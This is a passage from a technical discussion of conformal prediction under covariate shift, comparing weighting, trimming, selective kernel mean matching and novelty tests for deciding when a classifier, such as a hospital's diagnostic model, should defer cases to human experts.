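A density ratio is much easier to estimate if it depends only on which of a few groups an input belongs to. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a survey of students in which some schools are overrepresented but the sampling within each school is random. They assume that the user knows the proportion q_k of deployment inputs in each group k. If the calibration set has n_k examples from that group, the score of each one gets mass q_k/n_k, and the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the weighted distribution. The new input itself gets no mass. If a group has no calibration examples, its whole mass q_k is placed at infinity.

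Coverage is at least 1 − α minus the largest value of q_k/n_k among the observed groups. With ten equally common groups and 20 examples in each, coverage falls at most half a percentage point below 1 − α. An earlier and more general bound, by Lei and Candès, allows a loss that grows with the square root of the ratio of the number of groups to n. If groups average about ten examples each, the new bound approaches 1 − α as the number of groups grows, but the earlier one does not.

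The improvement comes from estimating the weights on the calibration set itself. If a group has too many calibration examples by chance, each one gets less weight, which offsets the excess. In a simulation with five groups and 100 calibration examples, weights estimated on a separate sample of the same size tended to give undercoverage, while weights estimated on the calibration set did not.

The method is awkward for deferral because its threshold is either finite for everyone or infinite for everyone. Suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients are children and the calibration set contains only adults. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the 94.7% quantile of the adult scores, and the system applies it to children as well. Total coverage remains about 90% even if the set misses every child's diagnosis, because adults are covered more often than required. If 20% of patients are children, the threshold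 is infinite, so adults also get all-inclusive sets even though there is plenty of data on them. The deferral rule would flag only the children in both cases, if the designer can recognise them as outside the support.

### Learning the threshold directly

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the density ratio, which is difficult for images and other inputs with many dimensions. They learn a function h(x) that gives the score threshold for each input. The method minimises

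E_P[ℓ(h(X), S)] + λ(β² E_P[h(X)²] − 2β E_Q[h(X)])

over the function h and a number β, where S is the nonconformity score and λ sets the strength of the second term. The pinball loss ℓ charges 1 − α per unit when the score exceeds the threshold and α per unit when the threshold exceeds the score. At α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low therefore costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, and the best constant threshold is the 90% quantile.

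The second term, the regularizer, pulls βh towards the density ratio w. Apart from a constant, the expression in brackets is the mean squared difference between βh and w, but a user can compute it by averaging over unlabelled inputs from calibration and deployment. The pinball loss connects h to coverage. If a small change of h in the direction of w doesn't change the average loss, then E_P[w(X) · 1{S ≤ h(X)}] = 1 − α, and the left side is the coverage under Q. Joshi and colleagues choose the regularizer so that it preserves coverage. If the class of functions is linear and contains w, the learned threshold meets the coverage target with unlimited data, and meets it up to an error term that the user can control when data are finite.

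In their experiments, the method outperformed existing ones on the crime data and on an image classification task. In Wang and Goel's comparison, its average coverage was close to the target on the wildlife photographs but fell far below it on the crime data when the proportion of Black residents shifted.

This repair has no placeholder and no test-point share. A set can still contain every answer if h(x) exceeds the highest possible score, but a lack of calibration examples doesn't automatically cause that. Part of the signal may remain, because the regularizer encourages higher thresholds where the density ratio is high, so underrepresented inputs should tend to get larger sets. A designer who wanted to defer on those inputs would have to choose a cut-off.

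### Where the finite threshold comes from

Someone who favours deferral can accept all of these methods and still ask what evidence supports the finite threshold. If the hospital will use its classifier only on patients over ninety, and only five of its 1,000 calibration patients are that old, every set is all-inclusive at α = 0.1. If another hospital contributes ten more such patients, the pooled threshold is finite and based on the scores of 15 patients over ninety. The hospital should then defer less, because it has more data on the patients it will treat.

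Dropping the placeholder also makes the threshold finite, with or without a cap on the ratios, even though the hospital has no new information about patients over ninety. The threshold is then the largest of the original five scores, which a new patient's score will exceed about one time in six, too often for α = 0.1. Wang and Goel's full procedure would avoid this mistake. With a cap of 20, the clipping bias is 90%, so the corrected target is far above 100% and the threshold is infinite again.

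No method can avoid the problem entirely. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove a result similar to the earlier argument about children, but for coverage averaged over the whole deployment population. If groups with no calibration examples make up more than α of that population, guaranteeing coverage of numerical answers again requires sets of infinite average length. Below α, a procedure can give these groups finite sets, but only by using the permitted errors on them, as in the hospital with 5% children. The guarantee then holds on average across patients, but it doesn't establish whether the system should act on its answer for a child.

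The two sides may be closer than this suggests. Wang and Goel themselves list, as future work, dividing the inputs into two parts. Coverage would be nearly exact in one part, and the excess coverage would be confined to the other, which should be rare under the calibration distribution. With a clipped procedure of that kind, the hospital would again know which patients to send to a pathologist.

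## The case for checking support first and calibrating on what remains

Before computing any threshold, a hospital could also decide which patients to send to a pathologist. A separate rule would compare each new input with the calibration inputs and set it aside if it resembled too few of them. The hospital would use weighted conformal prediction for the rest, and an all-inclusive set would at most be a backup for cases the rule missed.

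Checking support first would let the hospital choose its deferral rate and its error rate separately, whereas under the deferral rule α fixes both. It would also reduce the very large weights that can let a few calibration examples determine everyone's threshold, so unusual patients would have less effect on ordinary ones.

Filtering alone can't make an all-inclusive set finite, at least when the density ratios are known. Removing some deployment inputs multiplies the ratios of all the others by the same constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Calibration examples that resemble only the removed inputs lose their weight, so the test-point share of a remaining input can't fall, and may rise. Any gain must come from a more stable threshold or, when the ratios are estimated, from better estimates.

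### Trimming in causal inference

Researchers who estimate treatment effects from observational data have long used a rule of this kind. They compare treated people with similar untreated people, which is difficult when nearly everyone with certain characteristics gets the treatment. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x is treated. If outcomes are equally variable in both groups, a person's contribution to the variance of the estimated average effect is proportional to 1/(e(1 − e)). Someone with a score of 0.01 therefore contributes about 25 times as much as someone with a score of 0.5.

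In 2009, Richard Crump and colleagues worked out which people to drop to minimize this variance. The best cut-off depends on how the scores are distributed, but they found that dropping everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 is a good approximation. The estimate then applies only to the people who remain. Because the rule ignores outcomes, researchers can't use it to select people who happened to respond well.

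The rule carries over to prediction if deployment replaces treatment. Suppose a designer pools equal numbers of calibration and deployment inputs, and let e(x) be the probability that a pooled input x came from deployment. The ratio of deployment density to calibration density at x is then e(x)/(1 − e(x)), so e(x) = 0.9 corresponds to a ratio of 9. Only the upper cut-off matters, because inputs with a low ratio have plenty of calibration examples.

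With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the deferral rule sends a case to a human only when its ratio exceeds about 111, so trimming at 0.9 would send many more. It would do so however large the calibration set became, because the trimming cut-off depends on the distribution of scores and not on the number of examples. Such a cut-off makes sense for estimating an average effect precisely, but a hospital that wants prediction sets would need its own reason to choose 0.9.

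### Selective kernel mean matching

Laghuvarapu and colleagues apply the idea to conformal prediction for drug discovery. They suggest that medical models could defer unfamiliar cases to clinicians in the same way.

They start from kernel mean matching, which finds weights for the calibration inputs without estimating either density. It represents each input x by a possibly infinite list of features φ(x) and chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the calibration features as close as possible to the average of the deployment features. A kernel function, which measures how similar two inputs are, defines the features implicitly. With a suitable kernel, two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the weights must average roughly 1.

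If a fifth of the patients are children, no weighting of adults will produce a good match. The selective version therefore adds a selection variable aⱼ, between 0 and 1, for each of the m deployment inputs z₁, …, zₘ. It minimises

‖ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(Xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(zⱼ) ‖²

over the weights and the selection variables together. The average weight must stay close to the average selection variable, which must be at least τ, the minimum acceptance fraction. Without τ, the optimiser could achieve a perfect match by setting everything to zero.

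With the calibration weights held fixed, a slight increase in aⱼ worsens the match if zⱼ resembles the selected deployment inputs more than it resembles the weighted calibration inputs. Laghuvarapu and colleagues show that, in the solution, inputs whose effect on the mismatch is above a common cut-off get a selection variable of 0, those below it get 1, and only those exactly at it can get a value in between. A child who resembles many other patients in deployment but no adult in the calibration set should get a value near 0.

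The full procedure has two stages, selection and then calibration:

1. Solve the joint problem to obtain the selection variables.
2. Keep the deployment inputs whose selection variable is at least 0.2 and reject the others.
3. Run ordinary kernel mean matching between the calibration set and the inputs that remain.
4. Use the 1 − α quantile of the weighted calibration scores as the threshold for all of these inputs.

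Any coverage claim then applies only to the inputs the system answers. It is also approximate, and its error depends on how closely the averages match and how evenly the weights are spread.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the procedure on five data sets, in each of which a neural network predicts whether a molecule has a certain property, such as toxicity. To create a shift, they put the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of the data set into the test set. They used τ = 0.5 and B = 30 throughout and averaged over five runs. At a target of 90%, the results were:

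| Data set | Calibration molecules | Coverage without weights | Coverage with kernel mean matching | Coverage with the selective version | Test molecules rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 1,092 | 69.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 29% |
| BBB-Martins | 305 | 43.9% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 40% |
| hERG | 2,017 | 91.2% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 23% |
| HIV | 6,169 | 68.4% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 38% |
| Tox21 | 1,090 | 58.6% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 42% |

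Selection clearly helped on HIV and Tox21. Averaged over coverage targets from 50% to 90%, the selective version came closest on all five data sets. But it had to cover only the molecules it kept, while the other methods had to cover all of them. Laghuvarapu and colleagues don't report how ordinary kernel mean matching did on the molecules that the selective version kept, so some of the improvement may come from dropping hard cases.

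They don't report the size of the sets either. Each task has only two classes, so a set with both of them rules nothing out. The selective version kept 58% to 77% of the molecules, but the share that received a useful answer could be much lower.

The clearest warning comes from BBB-Martins, a dataset on whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, where coverage was more than 20 percentage points below the target even after the filter had removed 40% of the test molecules. The small calibration set may partly explain this. The relation between structure and property may also differ for the remote molecules. If so, the covariate-shift assumption fails, no choice of weights would fix the problem, and a check on the inputs can't detect the change.

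### The acceptance fraction as a budget

The user can choose τ to match the number of deferred cases that people can review. For example, a hospital whose pathologists can read 30% of all cases might set τ to 0.7. The match is only approximate, because τ limits the average of the selection variable, while the filter accepts every input whose selection variable is above 0.2. This is why acceptance rates in the experiments were well above 50% when τ was 0.5.

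A budget makes the human workload easier to plan, but it doesn't adjust to the number of unfamiliar cases. Suppose 40% of the patients in a new intake are children. With τ = 0.7, the children's selection variables must average at least 0.25 even if every adult has a value of 1. Some children therefore pass the filter and get a threshold computed from adults. Under the deferral rule, more children would mean more deferrals. The budget also makes each patient's result depend on the rest of the batch, because the optimiser selects from the whole batch. A patient who arrives later has no selection variable.

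An all-inclusive set could be a backstop here, but the published procedure never produces one, because its threshold leaves out the placeholder at infinity and is therefore always finite. Restoring the placeholder isn't straightforward, since kernel mean matching produces weights only for the calibration examples. A cautious designer could give every new input the largest permitted weight, B. With B = 30 and the 305 calibration molecules of BBB-Martins, the test-point share would be about 9%, which is too low for an all-inclusive set at a 90% target. It would be lower still on the four larger data sets. With capped weights, a backstop therefore needs an uncapped density ratio from another source.

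### Novelty tests with conformal p-values

A novelty test examines inputs one at a time. The designer chooses a score that is higher for more unusual inputs, computes it on n calibration inputs, and gives a new input the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

If the new input comes from the calibration distribution, its p-value has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. A hospital that defers whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore sends at most about 5% of familiar cases to a pathologist unnecessarily. The test needs no labels. *ConfHit* (2026) explains that prediction sets are based on the same quantity. Applied to a nonconformity score, the formula gives a p-value for each possible answer, and the prediction set contains the answers whose p-values exceed α.

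A hospital that tests thousands of patients may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged cases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most r/m times the permitted rate, and flags the r inputs with the smallest p-values. Conformal p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) prove that this dependence is positive and that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, on average over calibration sets. They also construct p-values that are valid for the user's particular calibration set.

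These guarantees limit unnecessary deferrals but not the number of unfamiliar inputs that pass the test. That number depends on how well the score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Letting unfamiliar inputs through is the greater danger when the system acts on its own answers.

The limit on false alarms also applies only to inputs from the calibration distribution. Suppose again that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in calibration and a normal distribution with mean 2.5 in deployment. With x as the novelty score and a cut-off of 0.05, the test flags values above about 1.64, which make up 80% of deployment inputs. But about 25 of 500 calibration examples would fall in that region, and the deferral rule at α = 0.1 sends only 36% of deployment inputs to a human. To flag the same 36%, the novelty test would need a cut-off of about 0.002, the smallest p-value that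 500 examples can produce.

### Why weighted tests lose power where support is missing

The obvious correction is to weight the p-value by the density ratio, so that inputs which are common in deployment no longer look unusual. The weighted p-value is

p = (total weight of calibration inputs with scores at least as high as the new one + w(x)) / (W + w(x)).

The numerator of the p-value always includes the new input's own weight, so the p-value can't fall below w(x)/(W + w(x)), the test-point share, however strange the input is. If five calibration patients are over ninety and the hospital will serve only such patients, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6. At a cut-off of 0.1, no patient over ninety can fail the test, even if the slide has a coffee stain.

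The same inequality produces the all-inclusive set. When the test-point share exceeds α, every possible answer has a p-value above α, so the prediction set excludes none. A weak test of the answers errs toward caution by enlarging the set, whereas a weak test for novelty can let novel inputs pass.

Unlike a support check, a weighted test also checks whether an input is unusual for deployment. If a fifth of the hospital's patients are children, a child is normal there and shouldn't be flagged, even though the calibration set contains no children. A designer who wants to know whether the calibration data cover an input should leave the test unweighted. A designer who wants the weighted test for something else, such as catching damaged slides, can catch the uncovered inputs it misses by also deferring every input whose test-point share exceeds the test's cut-off. This view allows the share to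 be used as a backstop in this way.

### The 2026 anomaly-detection study

In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measured how much power the tests lose because of the lower limit. They randomly split each of nine standard data sets 20 times, with about 5% anomalies in each test set, and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. They estimated the density ratios with a random forest and clipped the most extreme ones. Weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that Benjamini–Hochberg requires, so they used a procedure by Jin and Candès instead for the weighted tests.

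They compared the plain weighted p-value with two alternatives. The first, a randomised p-value, multiplies the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the lower limit, but an input more unusual than every calibration example gets a p-value drawn uniformly between 0 and its test-point share. If that share is 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.05, even the most extreme anomaly has only a one in four chance of being detected.

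The second alternative, which Hennhöfer and Preisach propose, replaces each calibration score sᵢ with a smooth bump of width h. The p-value of a new score s is the weighted area under the bumps to the right of s:

p = 1 − Σᵢ (wᵢ/W) Φ((s − sᵢ)/h),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a bump, for example the normal one. The new input's weight no longer appears, so the p-value can approach zero. The average proportion of anomalies that each test found was:

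| Data set | Calibration examples | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted and randomised | Weighted and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 41.7% |
| Ionosphere | 112 | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 35.0% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 26.7% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 0% | 1.4% | 11.7% |
| Cardio | 827 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
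| Musk | 1,482 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 2,199 | 25.9% | 24.9% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| Mammography | 5,461 | 5.2% | 3.8% | 4.3% | 7.7% |

The effect of weighting is clearest on WDBC, a set of breast tumour measurements. The unweighted test found 28% of the anomalies, while the weighted test found none in any of the 20 trials until smoothing raised its share to 35%. On four other data sets the unweighted test found nothing either, so weighting can't be the cause there. In WBC, for example, the lowest possible unweighted p-value is 1/107. With 56 test inputs, Benjamini–Hochberg flags an input with that p-value only if it flags at least six inputs in total, and the test sets held about three anomalies each.

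The study used random splits, so it contains no deliberate shift for the weights to correct. It therefore measures how much weighting hurts performance without such a shift, and smoothing without weights did at least as well as smoothing with them on every data set. The main difference between the calibration and test inputs was the anomalies. A random forest that learns this difference gives anomalies high density ratios, which raises the lower limit for the inputs that the test should flag.

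Smoothing also gives up the finite-sample guarantee, since its p-values are valid only in the limit of large samples. Still, the average proportion of false discoveries with weighted smoothing exceeded 10% on only one data set, Satellite, where it was 11.2%. For a patient over ninety whose score is above all five relevant calibration scores, the smoothed p-value depends mainly on the width and shape of the bumps. The hospital can again flag such a patient, but it does so by assuming how scores behave where it has observed none.

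### Classifiers that return an empty set

A classifier can also run a separate novelty test for each possible answer and return the set of answers that pass. If none passes, the set is empty. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) treats an empty set as "I don't know". The method estimates p(x | y), the density of inputs within each class y, and sets a cut-off for each class so that the densities of a proportion 1 − α of its held-out examples reach it. The set for a new input contains every class whose density at that input reaches that class's cut-off.

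Most classifiers instead estimate p(y | x), the probability of each class given the input. These probabilities add up to 1 for every input, so a classifier can give one class a high probability even when the input is unlike any training example. Cut-offs on p(y | x) can also produce empty sets, but they do so most readily when all classes are equally likely, and the set should then include all of them.

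Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At α = 0.01, the method returned the empty set for all 100 images of random noise. At α = 0.5, it also returned the empty set for 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, while a standard network assigned seven of them to classes such as "spider web" with a probability above one half. For a photograph of a boxing match, which isn't an ImageNet class, the method returned the empty set once α reached 0.55.

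Those last two settings would cause too many errors on ordinary inputs to be practical. At α = 0.5, the set omits the correct class for about half of all ordinary photographs, and a quarter of them get an empty set. A strict error rate is enough to reject noise, but it did not reject the boxing photograph. A hospital's unfamiliar patients are likely to resemble its familiar ones more than noise resembles a photograph, so they would probably also be harder to reject than noise.

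*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) improves the tests by using unlabelled deployment inputs. (This is Rob Tibshirani, not the Ryan Tibshirani of weighted conformal prediction.) Its method, BCOPS, trains one classifier per class to distinguish examples of that class from deployment inputs. It then ranks the new input against held-out examples of the class and excludes the class if the new input ranks among the lowest proportion α. This uses differences between classes, which separate density estimates ignore. In one example, two classes differ clearly in only one of ten input variables. Sets based on the true densities still contain both classes for many inputs, because the other nine variables obscure the difference.

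BCOPS rests on a different assumption from weighted conformal prediction. Guan and Tibshirani assume that deployment inputs are a mixture of the known classes, possibly in new proportions, and one new class missing from the labelled data. The distribution of inputs within each known class must stay the same. Weighted conformal prediction assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of answers given an input stays the same, and every answer must already be among the known classes.

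An empty set means that no known answer fits the input, while an all-inclusive set means that the data can't rule out any known answer. If a child has a listed disease that looks different in children, an empty set is a mistake and counts against coverage, but an all-inclusive set contains the right diagnosis. If an adult has a disease that isn't on the list, both sets miss the diagnosis, and the all-inclusive set also wrongly suggests to the pathologist that the disease is on the list.

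## The error rate on the inputs that are still answered

The hospital acts on the classifier's prediction sets for every patient it doesn't refer to a pathologist, so it needs to know how often those sets miss the correct diagnosis. The coverage theorem doesn't provide that rate, because every all-inclusive set counts as a success.

Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients and its sets contain the correct diagnosis for exactly 900 of them. If 300 patients get all-inclusive sets, which contain every possible diagnosis, then all 100 misses must be among the other 700 patients. The error rate for those 700 is 14.3% rather than 10%.

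### A floor under informative coverage

Ying and colleagues use the term informative coverage for the coverage among inputs that get a finite threshold. Let F be the probability that a deployment input gets one. Total coverage then has two parts:

total coverage = (1 − F) + F × informative coverage.

Since total coverage is at least 1 − α, it follows that

informative coverage ≥ 1 − α/F.

At α = 0.1, this floor is 85.7% when the system defers 30% of inputs and 80% when it defers half. If the system defers 90%, the floor is zero, so the theorem would hold even if the system made an error on every input it answered.

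The same difficulty arises whenever someone applies an average guarantee to a selected group. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines coverage conditional on selection for rules that may depend on both the calibration data and the test inputs. Deferral is such a rule, because the test-point share depends on the calibration weights.

Ying and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If the average of w(X)^(1+δ) under P is finite for some δ of at least 1, then

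informative coverage ≤ 1 − α/F + C / (F · n^(δ/(1+δ))),

where C is a constant. The last term shrinks as n grows, so with a large calibration set informative coverage is close to the floor. But for a fixed shift F also approaches 1 as n grows, and the floor itself rises to 1 − α. The loss therefore disappears with enough calibration data. When the calibration set is small for the size of the shift, which is when the system defers often, the upper bound may be too loose to say where informative coverage lies.

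### An example with 81 patients

A small example shows what determines the error rate on answered inputs. Let α = 0.1, and suppose there are 81 patients, 80 with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 20. One of the 81 is the new patient, but we don't know which, and the other 80 form the calibration set. As in the ranking argument behind weighted conformal prediction, each patient's chance of being the new one is proportional to their weight. The chance is 1% for each patient with weight 1 and 20% for the patient with weight 20.

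If the heavy patient is the new one, the test-point share is 0.2 and the system defers. If a light patient is the new one, the share is 0.01 and the system answers. So F = 0.8, and the floor is 87.5%. Coverage among the answered patients depends on where the heavy patient's score falls:

- If it is the lowest score, it puts 20% of the mass at the bottom of the ranking. The 90% quantile is then the 70th of the 80 light scores. The sets miss the ten patients above it and cover 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.
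- If it is the highest score, the light patients together hold only 80% of the mass, so the 90% quantile is the heavy patient's score. Every light score lies below it, and coverage is 100%.
- If the heavy patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 81 ranks, coverage averages 88.3%.

The procedure allows errors on 10% of the total mass. The heavy patient's 20% never produces an error, so all of the allowed errors can fall on the light patients. A high score from the heavy patient makes these errors less likely, because it raises the threshold whenever that patient is in the calibration set. Answered patients therefore have a lower error rate when the underrepresented cases are harder for the model than the common ones. When the two are equally hard, coverage among answered patients is still slightly below the target.

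Deferring on some inputs does not weaken the coverage guarantee for the rest when every possible test input has the same weight, as in the earlier example of a classifier used only on patients over ninety. Whether the system answers then depends only on how many such patients the calibration set contains. If there are at least nine, the system answers, and the ordinary ranking argument gives coverage of at least 90%. If 1% of the calibration distribution is over ninety and n = 1,000, F is about 67% and the floor is 85%, which is at least five percentage points too low. The same holds if n grows while the over-nineties become proportionally rarer. Ying and colleagues describe C as depending only on δ, but this case shows that it must also grow with the density ratio.

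### How large the loss is in simulations

In Ying and colleagues' main illustration, deployment inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9. Calibration inputs have the same variance and a mean μ between 0 and 6. They set a coverage target of 90%, used calibration sets of 10, 50 or 100 examples, and ran each setting 10,000 times. As μ increased, total coverage stayed above 90%, but finite intervals became rarer and informative coverage fell below the target. Informative coverage fell further with smaller calibration sets.

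The density ratio here is exp((μ² − 2μx)/18), which allows a rough estimate of the deferral rates. At μ = 0 the ratio is 1 everywhere, and all intervals are finite even with ten calibration examples. At μ = 6, the rule of thumb from the first section gives deferral rates of about 42% with 100 examples, 56% with 50 and 83% with ten. The corresponding floors are about 83%, 77% and 42%. The true deferral rates are probably higher, since the weights in a typical sample sum to less than n.

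A second simulation kept the same deployment distribution and used 100 calibration examples from narrower distributions centred at −3 or 3. The density ratios were known, and there were 5,000 replications:

| Calibration mean and variance | Total coverage | Finite intervals | Informative coverage | Floor (1 − α/F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 1 | 94.8% | 41.2% | 87.5% | 75.7% |
| 3 and 1 | 94.8% | 39.7% | 86.9% | 74.8% |
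| −3 and 4 | 91.5% | 73.3% | 88.4% | 86.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 91.8% | 72.5% | 88.6% | 86.2% |

The shortfall is modest. With a calibration variance of 1, the system deferred about 60% of inputs and missed the target by about three points, while the theorem allows a miss of about 15. The upper bound doesn't apply to any of the four settings, because the squared density ratio has an infinite average in each. The model's training inputs were spread evenly between −20 and 20 and the noise was the same everywhere, so an input's score probably had little to do with its weight, as in the third case of the 81-patient example, which also fell slightly short.

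Frequent deferral doesn't always lower informative coverage below the target. In the earlier simulation with ten strongly correlated variables, almost half of the intervals from the best single source were infinite, but the finite ones contained the true answer 92.6% of the time. This is possibly because a few heavily weighted calibration examples often pushed the threshold up, as happens when the heavily weighted patient has the highest score. The density ratios were also estimated, which makes the result harder to interpret.

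Informative coverage also depends on the quality of the model. Ying and colleagues repeated a simulation in which the variance of the calibration inputs changed, this time with a model trained on much noisier data. Informative coverage rose because the less accurate model produced larger scores and therefore longer intervals. So a hospital can't take high informative coverage as a sign of a good classifier. It also can't infer informative coverage from the deferral rate, which is the same for both models.

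### Lowering α

One remedy is to run the whole procedure at a stricter level α′, deferring whenever the test-point share exceeds α′. If F(α′) is the probability of a finite threshold at that level, informative coverage is at least 1 − α′/F(α′). This reaches the original target of 1 − α when

α′ ≤ α × F(α′).

For the 81 patients, α′ = 0.08 is enough, because the system still answers 80% of the time. When the heavy patient has the lowest score, the threshold rises from the 70th light score to the 72nd, and the sets cover exactly 90% of the light patients. This adds no deferrals, because no patient has a share between 0.08 and 0.1.

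A stricter level usually causes more deferrals. The earlier example used normal distributions with mean 0 in calibration and 2.5 in deployment, and 500 calibration examples. At α = 0.1, the system answers about 64% of inputs, which suggests an α′ of 0.064. But at that level it answers only about 56%, and the floor is just under 89%. Repeating the correction leads to an α′ of about 0.053. The system then defers about 47% of inputs instead of 36%.

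Sometimes no level satisfies the condition. Suppose patients over ninety make up 1% of the calibration distribution and n = 1,000. An α′ of 0.05 would satisfy the condition only if the thresholds were finite at least half the time, but they are finite less than 1% of the time. Every other level also fails, even though the sets already cover at least 90% of the patients the system answers. The correction assumes the worst case, in which all the permitted errors fall on answered inputs, and that doesn't happen here.

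The hospital can estimate F(α′) from unlabelled inputs, which should come from outside the calibration set because the theorem assumes a level chosen independently of that set. If the condition holds, the error rate across all answered patients is at most α, however the scores relate to the weights. It may be higher for some groups of these patients.

*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) addresses a similar problem, in which a user selects some test points and wants to limit the expected proportion of selected points whose prediction intervals miss the true value. It analyses an adjusted version of conformal prediction for the selected points, then proposes a method that calibrates conditionally on selection.

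### Fixing the accepted region first

The hospital could instead choose a region A of inputs in advance, send every patient outside it to a pathologist, and weight the calibration examples to match Q restricted to A. Coverage inside A is then at least 1 − α, by the earlier argument about the edge of the support, and patients outside A no longer count as successes.

Ying and colleagues use this construction when several labelled sources have separate supports. They calibrate separately on each source for inputs in its support and return the all-inclusive set everywhere else. The coverage guarantee then holds within each support. If one archive contained only adults and another only children, coverage would be at least 90% in each group, not just in the two combined.

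All-inclusive sets can still occur inside A, where they again count as successes. If an accepted input gets a finite threshold with probability F_A, the lower bound on coverage for accepted inputs with finite thresholds is 1 − α/F_A. The region A therefore has to be small enough that nearly all its inputs get finite thresholds, which keeps this bound close to 1 − α.

With the two normal distributions, the region x ≤ 2.5 contains half of the deployment inputs. The density ratio at x = 2.5 is about 23, and the calibration weights in the region sum to 250 on average, so a test point at x = 2.5 typically has about 8% of the total weight. By a rough calculation, fewer than 1% of accepted inputs get an infinite threshold, and informative coverage is at least 89.9%.

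Fixing the region leads to about as many deferrals as lowering α. In both cases, the system has to stop answering when the density ratio reaches roughly nα times the proportion of inputs it answers. But fixing the region lets the hospital know beforehand which patients the guarantee covers. If the hospital lowers α instead, whether a patient near the cut-off gets an answer can depend on the calibration sample.

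If A is hard to describe by hand, the hospital could use the selective kernel mean matching of Laghuvarapu and colleagues and accept approximate coverage. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) lists several recent methods that take a given selection rule and calibrate on the inputs it accepts. The paper's own method trains the selection rule and the intervals together. It does not include conformal calibration on the accepted inputs, which the paper leaves as an extension.

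### Coverage for a single calibration set

All the probabilities above are averages over calibration samples as well as patients, but the hospital has only one calibration sample. Suppose that sample contains exactly nine patients over ninety, and the hospital serves only such patients. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. If scores are continuous, coverage averages 90% over all such samples, but the probability that any one sample gives coverage below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

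*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) bounds the probability that a particular calibration set gives an error rate more than γ above α. Raising the coverage target by γ then keeps the error rate at or below α for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Without a shift, 1,000 calibration examples require a γ of about 3.9 percentage points. A shift increases the required γ. With a density ratio of at most 4 and α = 0.05, Pournaderi finds that at least 1,100 examples are needed to keep the raised target below 100%.

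This bound applies to the whole deployment population, and all-inclusive sets count as successes, so all errors fall on answered patients. For a given calibration set, the error rate among answered patients is the total error rate divided by the proportion of patients who get a finite threshold, which the hospital can estimate from unlabelled patients. If the total error rate is at most 6% and the system answers three-quarters of patients, at most 8% of the answers are wrong.

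The basic version of Pournaderi's bound requires a known maximum for the density ratio, so it doesn't apply to the two full normal distributions. It does apply inside the region x ≤ 2.5, where the ratio for the restricted population is at most about 46, but with a maximum that high, 500 calibration examples are far too few for a useful bound.

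## Which inputs the signal flags and which it misses

The deferral rule flags inputs that are much more common in deployment than in calibration. Many users would instead expect it to flag inputs that are unlike anything in the calibration data. An input often has both properties, but it can have either one without the other, even when the user knows the density ratio exactly.

### Inputs far from the calibration data on either side

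In the earlier example, the calibration inputs follow a standard normal distribution. With a deployment mean of 2 instead of 2.5 and 1,000 calibration examples, the density ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. At α = 0.1, the ratio passes the cut-off of about 111 at x ≈ 3.36, and about 9% of deployment inputs lie beyond that point. A calibration sample has on average 0.4 examples beyond it, so there is good reason to defer on these inputs.

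An input at −5 is exactly as far from the centre of the calibration data as an input at 5, but the rule treats them in opposite ways:

| Input x | Density ratio | Calibration examples expected at least as far out on that side | Test-point share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 | under 0.000001% | finite |
| 2 | 7.4 | 23 | 0.7% | finite |
| 3 | 55 | 1.3 | 5% | finite |
| 4 | 403 | 0.03 | 29% | infinite |
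| 5 | 2,981 | 0.0003 | 75% | infinite |

The weights make the calibration sample resemble the deployment population, most of which lies between 0 and 4, so the input at −5 gets a threshold that suits inputs in that range. The total weight of the 1,000 calibration examples is about 163 million times the weight of this input, but probably none of them is anywhere near −5.

This is consistent with the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues, which guarantees coverage on average over deployment inputs. Only about one in 800 billion deployment inputs is −5 or lower, so average coverage would barely change even if every prediction set there were wrong. In general, a region's share of the deployment population is at most its share of the calibration distribution times the highest density ratio in the region. When both that calibration share and that ratio are low, the region contributes almost nothing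 to average coverage.

The signal can miss inputs that don't come from the assumed deployment distribution. A technician may enter a measurement in the wrong units, or a patient may have a condition that nobody considered when the hospital described its future patients. Coverage averaged over other patients gives little assurance about such a patient. The system would act on a finite prediction set even though no similar calibration example supports it.

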